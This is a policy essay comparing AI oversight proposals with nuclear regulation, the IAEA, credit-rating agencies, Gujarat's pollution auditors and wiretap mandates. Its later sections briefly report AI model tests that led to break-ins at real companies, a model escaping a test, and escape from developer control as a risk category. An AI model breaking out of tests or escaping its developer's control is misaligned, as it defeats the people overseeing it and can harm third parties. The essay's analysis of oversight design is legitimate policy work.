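Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection in January 1975, and a separate agency, later part of the Energy Department, took over research and promotion.

Splitting up the AEC removed the formal conflict of interest, but the NRC inherited its regulators and many of their habits. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly cut back the cooling water. NRC staff knew about the incident but did not warn other plants. In March 1979 a similar sequence of events melted about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. President Carter's commission of inquiry concluded that the NRC still sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety.

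Japan offers better evidence for separating regulation from promotion. Its nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. After a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down, a parliamentary inquiry blamed regulatory capture, and Japan set up a separate regulator the next year. Nobody can show that an independent agency would have demanded a higher sea wall in time, but this one had little reason to. The US Commerce Department now has a similar dual role in AI, since it promotes American technology abroad and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models.

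Critics of the split say it replaced one bias with another. The NRC is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for the electricity reactors produce, so it has the same reason to be too cautious as an official who reviews medicines. Congress partly accepted this criticism in 2024, when it told the NRC to add to its mission statement that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

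The critics point out that American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The split can explain only part of this collapse, and perhaps not much of it, because demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled coal-fired stations too.

### Licensing and the cost of reactors

Reactors were getting more expensive while the AEC was still promoting them. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that put the increase at 15 to 20 per cent in the year to March 1968. Higher labour and material costs accounted for about 6 per cent. The report attributed the rest to more expensive borrowing, longer schedules, new interpretations of the safety requirements, and money that builders set aside because they expected more such changes.

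Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, compared 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a standard design did not lower costs; in three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

One study divided the increase in construction costs for a typical nuclear plant design between 1976 and 1987 into 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. Safety rules could have caused much of this, since engineers had to redo work when requirements changed, but the accounts do not separate the effect of the rules from that of bad management.

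Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its direct cost (materials and labour) more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase to safety inspection and quality control that slowed work on site, roughly another 30 per cent to changes in design and engineering practice, and the remaining 40 per cent to falling productivity with no direct link to safety rules. In interviews from the period, workers said they lost three quarters of their scheduled hours, mostly because tools were missing, work areas were crowded or crews got in each other's way.

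The containment building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant, so the 30 per cent figure does not prove that regulation caused a third of the rise in the price of nuclear power, as people sometimes claim. Even for the building, 30 per cent may be too low, because some design changes also had safety aims, including a new cooling system that relies less on operators but needs a much thicker steel shell.

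Other estimates are also consistent with the increase in cost having several causes. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, a study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that reactors needed 25 to 50 per cent more material in 1980 than in the early 1970s, far too little to explain the increase. Some of the new rules were responses to real accidents. A Cato Institute article, which is otherwise sceptical of nuclear regulation, gives the example of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire started when a worker used a candle to look for air leaks, and it burned cables that reactor safety systems depended on.

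In Wiener's terms, the added expense of a reactor is an ordinary cost. It creates a second-order risk if it leads a utility to burn coal instead, because coal smoke kills people. The number of deaths depends on what replaces the nuclear power, and the best evidence on that comes from reactors that governments closed.

### Health effects of closing reactors

Germany had 17 reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident. It shut eight almost at once and two more by the end of 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) used hourly data from 2010 to 2017 to train a model that predicts each German power station's electricity output from demand, weather and fuel prices. They then ran the model with and without the closures.

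The closures cut nuclear output by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 38 per cent. Hard coal replaced more than half of that, and imports and gas most of the rest. The economists estimated that the extra coal and gas generation caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year, based on each station's emission rates and published estimates of the damage to health.

| Yearly effect of the German closures | Billion dollars |
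|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs and imports | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| **Total, before rounding** | **12.2** |

The size of the loss is uncertain. A second method, which used readings from pollution monitors near the power stations, produced an estimate of damage from deaths only about half as large, partly because it covered fewer pollutants and only people living within 20 kilometres. The total falls to 10.4 billion dollars if the closures also sped up wind and solar construction, and to 6.4 billion if each life is valued at 3 million dollars instead of 7.9 million. The climate figure is also uncertain, because European power stations share a capped pool of carbon permits, so extra emissions in Germany may have meant fewer elsewhere. The journal version,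 *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (2022), gives a lower range of 3 to 8 billion euros a year.

Even the bottom of that range is hard to justify by the risk of an accident. In the working paper, Jarvis and colleagues assume that the reactors would otherwise have closed by 2032. They estimate that the phase-out would cost about 250 billion dollars over the 21 years to then, and that an accident like Fukushima would cost up to 750 billion. The chance of such an accident in Germany over that period would have to be about one in three for the expected cost of an accident to match the cost of the phase-out. Even at 3 billion euros a year, it would have to be nearly one in ten. They cite an estimate of a 50 per cent chance of such an accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so its share of that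 risk over 21 years would be 1 per cent at most if its reactors were as safe as average.

In Japan, shutting down reactors caused harm by raising electricity prices. All the country's reactors had stopped by May 2012, and power companies imported more coal, gas and oil. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38 per cent around Tokyo, where reactors had supplied 28 per cent of the power, and by 15 per cent in Chugoku, where they had supplied 3 per cent. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) used regional differences in the timing and size of the increases to study their effects, comparing monthly prices, household spending on electricity, temperatures and deaths in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. It found that people used less electricity a month or two after a price rise, especially in winter, and that more of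 them then died from cold weather.

They estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths from higher prices between 2011 and 2014. The 21 cities have 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean more than 4,500 deaths. The economists compare this with a projection of 130 eventual deaths from Fukushima's radiation.

That comparison leaves out people who died because of the evacuation. In an earlier brief for the Cato Institute, the same economists count 1,232 such deaths. Including them would bring the accident's toll to 1,362, slightly more than the deaths estimated for the 21 cities. The claim that the halt killed more people than the accident therefore depends on extending the result to towns and villages outside the data, some of which use kerosene for heating. Evacuation is also a protective measure, so any unnecessary deaths it caused are themselves a second-order risk.

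Oil prices also complicate the Japanese result. Okinawa had no nuclear power, yet its electricity price rose by 14 per cent, so the halt cannot have caused the whole increase elsewhere. However, the estimate covers only deaths from higher electricity prices and leaves out any from burning more fossil fuel.

Both studies measure the effect of shutting down working reactors, not the effect of licensing. A utility that cannot get a licence for a new reactor has years to find an alternative, which might be coal but might also be gas or wind. To estimate deaths from American licensing, researchers would need to know how many reactors the rules prevented, what utilities ran instead, and how many accidents the rules avoided. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was more like a shutdown, because customers were already using Fable 5 when they lost access to it.

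### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries with nuclear technology share it for peaceful purposes under international supervision. The programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Under its founding statute, it must both spread the benefits of atomic energy and check that nobody uses its help for military purposes, a double task much like the AEC's.

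India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, showed the risk of supplying nuclear technology without IAEA inspection. Canada had supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States had provided heavy water to run it, in return for a promise of peaceful use. India made the plutonium for the explosion in that reactor.

In *Spreading Temptation*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. Civil projects train scientists and supply equipment that can also help build a bomb, which makes a weapons programme cheaper and leaders more confident that it will work.

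Nicholas Miller, by contrast, found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or obtain weapons. Miller accepts that a civil programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also attracts attention from foreign intelligence services, and that a government dependent on imported fuel and parts has more to lose from sanctions.

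The two findings can largely be reconciled, because Fuhrmann counted agreements of many kinds, including those for research and training, while Miller looked at programmes to generate power. India's plutonium, for example, came from a research reactor. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civil help. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found that IAEA assistance with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and separating plutonium, was associated with starting weapons programmes. The danger seems to lie mainly in particular kinds of help, which an agency can choose not to give.

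Inspection has a mixed record. IAEA inspectors count and measure the nuclear material a government declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium elsewhere. The visits probably falsely reassured other governments. Member states responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that lets inspectors ask about undeclared activity.

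Inspectors did better in North Korea, where their samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. They could not make the country stop, and it tested a bomb in 2006. In South Africa, which had built six bombs and dismantled them, the agency checked the government's account of its material, and other countries could be reasonably confident that the weapons were gone.

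President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Inspection helped to keep the number down, but so did alliances, sanctions and the expense of a bomb, and nobody knows how much inspection contributed.

### Proposals for an AI agency

Interest in a similar agency for AI grew in the autumn of 2026. In September a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI.

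Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council on 23 September for looser measures: agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better ways to verify compliance, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). At the same meeting, Britain, France and China supported various forms of stronger public oversight, but the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, as quoted in The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

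American opposition matters more for an AI agency than it would have for the IAEA's inspections. Those inspections mainly cover countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the five powers that the 1968 non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear-armed accept them only where they choose. An AI agency on the same terms could leave out the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models.

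The agency would also need to offer countries something in return for inspection. If it followed Atoms for Peace, it might share advanced AI, and capability would spread much as Fuhrmann describes. The danger depends on what the agency hands over. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that received the weights could remove the safeguards, retrain the model for hacking and pass copies to others. As Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out, nobody could then recall the weights.

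Giving governments access to a model through the provider's own computers would be safer than giving them its weights, because the provider could watch for misuse and cut off a government that broke the rules. In this respect it would also be safer than nuclear assistance, since a country keeps a reactor after its supplier stops cooperating. The government's engineers would keep any skills they had learned, but these are much less dangerous than the weights.

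A body that both promoted and regulated AI could have the same conflict of interest as the AEC. If it had distributed a model to 50 countries, it would find it awkward to announce that the model was unsafe. The conflict would be worse if the body also ran a single state-backed AI project. Splitting the two roles, as the US did in 1974, has a drawback at the international level. If Miller is right, governments obey partly because they are supplied with useful technology. One agency could provide access and another inspect, with a rule that the first must act on the second's findings. As reported, the proposal by Finland, Norway and their partners is about safety and does not mention sharing technology, so it avoids the conflict but gives reluctant countries less reason to join.

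The IAEA's basic method, checking whether nuclear material is missing, would not work for AI models. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and if someone diverts that much, the declared stock is 8 kilograms short. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. According to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), the Russian researcher Vadim Kozyulin thinks an atomic-style agency for AI is unlikely for the related reason that the technology's spread is hard to control.

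Inspectors could count advanced chips and visit data centres instead, since these are physical objects. That might reveal a large undeclared training run, but running a stolen copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. An agency that certified a country's declared data centres could therefore give the same false assurance as the visits to Iraq. Developers might also turn to smaller models that the inspectors did not cover. Inspecting AI could also be riskier than inspecting nuclear material, because tests of AI models have already led to break-ins at real companies, while inspectors can measure plutonium without detonating it.

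A more modest proposal avoids most of these problems. On 13 October around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The body would not need to distribute technology or hold any models. The IAEA already does something similar. After the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about Chernobyl in 1986, governments agreed within five months on a treaty that requires early notice, through the agency, of any nuclear accident that could affect other countries.

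The registry would also create a smaller risk, because a report explaining exactly how a model escaped from a test could help someone repeat the attack, and the scientists want the entries to become public eventually. The body could share technical details with developers at once and publish them after the developers had fixed the weakness, although that would again mean trusting it with information that an attacker would like to steal.

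## Credit-rating agencies and officially recognised evaluators

An international AI agency would probably need its own inspectors. American lawmakers have so far relied more on private evaluators, as the country's financial regulators did with credit-rating agencies. The agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, from triple-A for the safest down to "junk". In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, officially recognised a few of them. Their mistakes contributed to the financial crisis of 2008.

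### How ratings gained legal force

John Moody began publishing ratings of railway bonds in 1909, and investors who found them useless could stop buying his manuals. In 1936, according to the Mercatus Center, a federal bank regulator barred banks from holding bonds that the rating agencies' manuals classed as "speculative". Insurance and pension regulators later adopted similar rules.

The SEC's 1975 rule concerned the capital that brokers must hold against losses. When a broker counts bonds towards that capital, it must value them below their market price, with a larger discount for poorly rated bonds. If the SEC had accepted any firm's ratings, a broker could have paid someone to rate its worst bonds as safe. The SEC therefore created a category, the "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", and admitted Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, as the Cato Institute recounts.

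A new agency could hardly become nationally recognised without customers, and few customers wanted ratings that did not count under the rules. The economist Lawrence White told the Senate banking committee in 2009 that the category had become a barrier to entry. The SEC admitted a few more agencies, but they merged, and by the end of 2000 only the original three were left.

### Partnoy's argument

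*The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets* (Partnoy, 1999) argued that a recognised rating agency sells regulatory licences as well as information. A licence entitles a bond's holder to better treatment under the rules. If a pension fund may hold only "investment-grade" bonds, meaning those rated above junk, it needs the rating even when its own analysts already know everything the agency knows. Borrowers will therefore pay for a rating that contains no new information. This challenges the usual defence of the agencies, which was that they depended on their reputations for business and so could not risk careless work.

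Partnoy pointed out that rating changes often came after bond prices had moved. The agencies had rated Orange County, California, highly until shortly before it went bankrupt in 1994, yet their business kept growing. He wanted regulators to replace ratings with credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for holding a bond rather than government debt. But spreads jump in a panic, so a rule based on them could force banks to sell when prices are already falling.

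His theory better explains why bad ratings went unpunished than why they were bad. The three agencies had the same official status when they rated ordinary companies, but those ratings held up much better in 2008 than their ratings of mortgage securities.

### The steps to 2008

In the early 1970s the agencies began charging bond issuers instead of the readers of their manuals. A company that borrowed every few years had little bargaining power with Moody's. But most mortgage securities came from a small group of investment banks, which brought many deals a year and could take the next one to a rival agency. The combined annual revenue of the three largest agencies rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. Most of the increase came from rating complex products, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

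To make these products, a bank pooled thousands of home loans and sold the right to the repayments in slices. Holders of the top slice were paid first, so they lost nothing until the lower slices were worthless. The lower slices were hard to sell, so banks bundled them into new pools called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry into the crisis, describes CDOs as a new source of demand for the lower slices. The agencies rated most of each CDO triple-A as well.

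Those ratings depended on how likely the loans were to fail together. Suppose a CDO holds 100 mortgage bonds, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, and its top slice loses money only if more than 20 fail. If the bonds fail independently, the chance of a loss is less than one in 1,000. If they would all fail together in a national fall in house prices, the chance is one in ten. The agencies badly underestimated this shared risk.

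Capital rules encouraged banks to buy highly rated mortgage securities. From 2001, an American bank had to hold at least $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 if it held the same loans packaged as triple-A securities. Many institutions therefore came to own similar assets, relying on ratings from the same few agencies. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

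The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in its final report of 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, and downgraded 73 per cent to junk. According to HousingWire, a Senate investigation concluded that the mass downgrades caused the market for these securities to collapse.

However, a downgraded security can still repay in full. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018) followed privately issued mortgage securities until 2013 and found that those originally rated triple-A had lost only 2.3 per cent on average. Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams estimated that write-downs on CDOs built from mortgage bonds came to about 65 per cent of the amount issued. The agencies' worst errors were therefore in rating CDOs, although even a bond that eventually paid in full could ruin a bank that had to sell it in 2008.

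Such forced sales were common because the largest investment banks had borrowed 30 dollars or more for each dollar of their own, much of it overnight. Lenders had also made loans to people who could not repay them. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on CDOs without setting aside the money, and regulators had failed to use powers they already had. House prices soared in Spain and Ireland too. The commission's majority called the rating agencies "key enablers" of the crisis, while three dissenting members included ratings under one of their ten essential causes. Nobody can say how much smaller the crisis would have been without official recognition, since many investors might have trusted the agencies anyway.

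### When false assurance does net harm

Manuel Adelino's *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009) offers some direct evidence of misplaced trust. Adelino checked whether investors had demanded higher interest on the mortgage securities that later did badly. They had for the lower-rated slices, so those buyers evidently had information beyond the rating. For triple-A slices, the interest rate at issuance did not predict later performance, so buyers of the supposedly safest slices seem to have added little judgement of their own.

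Trust in an officially recognised evaluator increases risk when its test is worse than the checks it replaces. In a hypothetical country, ten of every 100 new AI models would be dangerous in a hospital, and hospitals' own checks catch half of those, so five get through. The government then recognises an evaluator that catches three of the ten and approves the other seven. If hospitals keep checking and still catch half, three or four dangerous models get through. If they stop, all seven do, and patients are worse off than before. But if the evaluator catches eight of the ten, only two get through even if every hospital stops checking.

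People can also rely too much on an accurate result if they misunderstand what it covers. A bond rating was an opinion about repayment, not about the price a bank would get if it had to sell the bond quickly.

### Dodd-Frank

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and find other measures of risk. The SEC removed ratings from its 1975 capital rule at the end of 2013. Congress also made rating agencies easier to sue, including over ratings quoted in a bond's prospectus. The rating agencies immediately refused to let issuers quote their ratings, but an SEC rule still required a rating in the prospectuses of many asset-backed bonds. The SEC had to suspend that rule within days to keep the market for those bonds open.

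In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act, allowing for the state of the economy and of each company. The agencies gave lower ratings afterwards, but not more accurate ones. More companies with junk ratings went a year without defaulting, which the researchers counted as false warnings. These are the equivalent of wrongful refusals of medicines. Bond and share prices also reacted less when the agencies downgraded a company. The agencies seem to have protected themselves from blame by rating companies more pessimistically.

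This is good evidence that fear of lawsuits does not by itself make an evaluator more accurate. It is weaker evidence about Partnoy's remedy, because the data ended before the SEC removed ratings from its capital rule and covered corporate bonds, whose ratings were already fairly sound.

Regulators who stop using ratings need a replacement. In 2009, state insurance regulators replaced ratings with an asset manager's loss estimates when setting insurers' capital for mortgage securities. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi (2022) found that the new method removed the buffer against unexpected losses, and that insurers became much more likely to keep mortgage securities after a downgrade.

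Dodd-Frank did little about issuers paying for their own ratings, as Insurance Journal (2011) noted. In May 2010 the Senate had voted for a board that would choose which agency rated each new mortgage security or similar product. The final Act ordered only a study of the idea, and the SEC never set up the board.

### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers were already testing a similar idea on factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat had required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Some auditors charged less than it would have cost to take the measurements honestly.

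In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment in which the regulator changed this arrangement. It covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half, the regulator assigned auditors at random, a central pool paid them a fixed fee, and engineers repeated a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports. The other factories kept the old system.

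Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. The false readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms.

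Factories in the new system also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, as one would expect if they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator made random assignment standard in 2015.

The audits here became safer when the regulator centralised the hiring, payment and checking of auditors. It left the measuring to many auditors, so one firm's mistake affected only the factories assigned to it. The SEC did the reverse in 1975, when it relied on a few evaluators and let borrowers choose among them.

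The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most. It also depended on a regulator that wanted the truth. A state that preferred to protect its factories could have chosen lenient auditors or ignored the repeat measurements. And smoke is easier to check than most risks, since a second engineer can measure the same chimney a few weeks later. Nobody can confirm so quickly that a bond will be repaid in 20 years or that an AI model will never help with a biological weapon, though a second team can repeat a particular test of the model.

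### AI evaluators in law and in proposals

Five American measures would give private AI evaluators a formal role. Three are state laws, one is a voluntary agreement between companies and the White House, and one is a draft bill by Anthropic.

| Measure | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator | Legal protection for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | Usually the developer, but not according to the result | A state agency designates evaluators and can suspend them | None automatic; a court may consider the audit |
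| California AB 1405 | Left to other laws and the client | Usually the client | A state agency can investigate auditors and strike them off | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, but not according to the result | No routine check | None |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | Not specified; the company's board receives the reports | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Unclear | Unclear | The Commerce Department registers evaluators | Unclear |

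California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. A state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law. No developer has to use one. If someone sues over harm done by a model, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

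An early draft would have given developers much more protection. If a recognised body had certified a model, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The certificate would have been a regulatory licence in Partnoy's sense, worth buying even if the evaluation revealed nothing about the model. The final law avoids most of that danger, though a jury may still give an official-sounding audit more weight than it deserves.

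Newsom signed AB 1405 at the same time. From January 2029 only registered auditors may check whether an AI system's controls comply with California law. Registration requires information and a fee but no proof of skill, so it should keep out fewer newcomers than the SEC's category did. Auditors may not check their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final law drops that rule, so auditors still have some reason to please a company that might later hire them.

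AB 1405 also requires auditors to describe what they could not assess and what access they lacked. This is a sensible defence against false assurance, but only the company is entitled to the report, so customers may never learn about these gaps.

Illinois went further and made audits compulsory. Under SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Individuals cannot sue under the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

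Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither auditor nor developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, though the developer may forbid copying and note-taking. The developer must then publish the report within 30 days, with redactions. But the audit section does not require anyone to repeat any of the auditor's work, and such repeat checks were one of the changes made in Gujarat.

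The Illinois audit is also limited because the developer writes its own safety framework, and the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed it and met the law's other duties. A company with a weak framework could follow it perfectly. A clean audit gives the developer no immunity, and a bad one may become evidence against it in court, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). This gives developers a reason to fix problems, but also a reason to prefer an auditor who will not write them down.

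The White House accord of 29 September 2026 leaves even more to the companies. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI agreed to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether their safety controls work as intended. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It sets up no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology, in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). How much confidence the commitments deserve depends on who the companies hire and what those auditors may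 publish.

Anthropic's draft would create national rules and override some state laws, including some on outside evaluation. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and would have to report certain kinds of imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of finding them. This is useful because a developer could not keep the worst findings private, but it would not be enough by itself. Gujarat's auditors also reported to the regulator, and many of their reports were false when the factories chose and paid them.

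Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if there was a near-term risk that it would cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the department would need an order from a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This rule would probably have prevented the June order against Anthropic's models. Congress has good reason to get a second opinion on limits drafted by a company they would protect, though Anthropic's interest in the rule does not make it a bad one.

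### Applying the Gujarat method to AI

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, compares AI verification bodies with rating agencies because both are paid by the firms they assess. The bans on payment by result in SB 813 and SB 315 stop a developer from paying extra for a clean report, but not from hiring a different evaluator the next year. Payment can also be in kind. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, provided free by OpenAI, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. There is no sign that this influenced METR, but a smaller evaluator might hesitate to offend a company whose help it needs to do the work.

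Illinois's emergency management agency can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, which is part of what a central pool would need. With the legislature's permission, the agency could also collect the audit fees, assign the auditors, and pay a second team to repeat a sample of the audits.

Random assignment needs several competent firms, and few organisations can yet test a frontier model well. If only two qualified, developers would soon know both, and each firm's blind spots would affect half the industry. Developers might also object to an auditor who had just audited a rival. Repeating paperwork checks would be fairly safe, but each repeat of a dangerous hacking test would risk another accident like those at Irregular. The agency could reduce that risk by having the second team re-examine the records of most such tests instead of rerunning them.

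More laws requiring audits are likely. MLex (2026), a legal news service, quotes a policy analyst who calls the California laws a first step towards such requirements. At present California does not require developers to use its designated evaluators, and Illinois does not require its auditors to have that designation. If later laws or government contracts accept only designated evaluators, their approval will become valuable whether or not their tests are any good. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by assigning evaluators to developers and checking the evaluators' work before making their approval compulsory.

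## Mandated wiretap access and the security of overseers

Whoever evaluates an AI model needs access to it, and an intruder who takes over the evaluator's account gets the same access. Telephone companies have faced this problem for decades. Many governments make them build interception functions into their networks so that police with a court order can listen to a suspect's calls. A spy or criminal who gains control of those functions can use them too.

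In the United States the requirement comes from the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994. Phone companies must be able to single out one customer's calls and deliver them to the government, along with the numbers dialled. They must do this unobtrusively and without exposing anyone else's calls. To stop the police from switching on taps on their own, the Act also requires a company employee to switch on each one, a safeguard that works only while the company controls its equipment.

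### Vodafone Greece, 2004–05

From about August 2004 until March 2005, somebody secretly tapped more than a hundred mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network. The targets included the prime minister, many ministers, and the heads of the police, army and intelligence service, as well as journalists and lawyers, according to EDRi's *Government communication illegally wiretapped in Greece*. Investigators found rogue software in the network. Prevelakis and Spinellis, who wrote the best-known technical account, concluded that very skilled people had either broken in from outside or been helped by an insider.

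The intruders' software exploited the lawful-interception function in Vodafone's telephone exchanges, as Spinellis explained on his blog. This function came with the equipment, but Vodafone had not bought the system its staff would have used to order and record lawful taps, so the intruders could use the function without leaving the usual records. Manufacturers sell similar exchanges in many countries, so one government's interception rules can create a risk for phone users elsewhere.

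Vodafone removed the software before the authorities could trace the culprits. They were still unknown when Blaze discussed the case in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal* (2007). In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official, but no conviction is known. The intruders were skilled enough that they might have succeeded without a ready-made tapping function, though it must have saved them a lot of work.

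### The Salt Typhoon intrusions

In 2024, American investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into several of the largest US phone companies. That November, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information covered by court-ordered police requests (FBI and CISA, 2024). The FBI repeated these findings in an appeal for tips the following April (FBI, 2025).

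A senior FBI official told reporters in December that the hackers had entered the CALEA wiretap systems, but that these were only one of several targets and not always the way in, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). At two companies, the hackers had explored other parts of the network first. Early coverage had concentrated on the wiretap systems, which made it seem that CALEA had let the hackers in.

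The companies had many other weaknesses. A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 had already warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, according to Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. A House committee later found that three Chinese state-owned carriers, though barred from connecting directly to US networks, still had a physical presence in American data centres. This may have given the hackers an entry point, according to Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks*.

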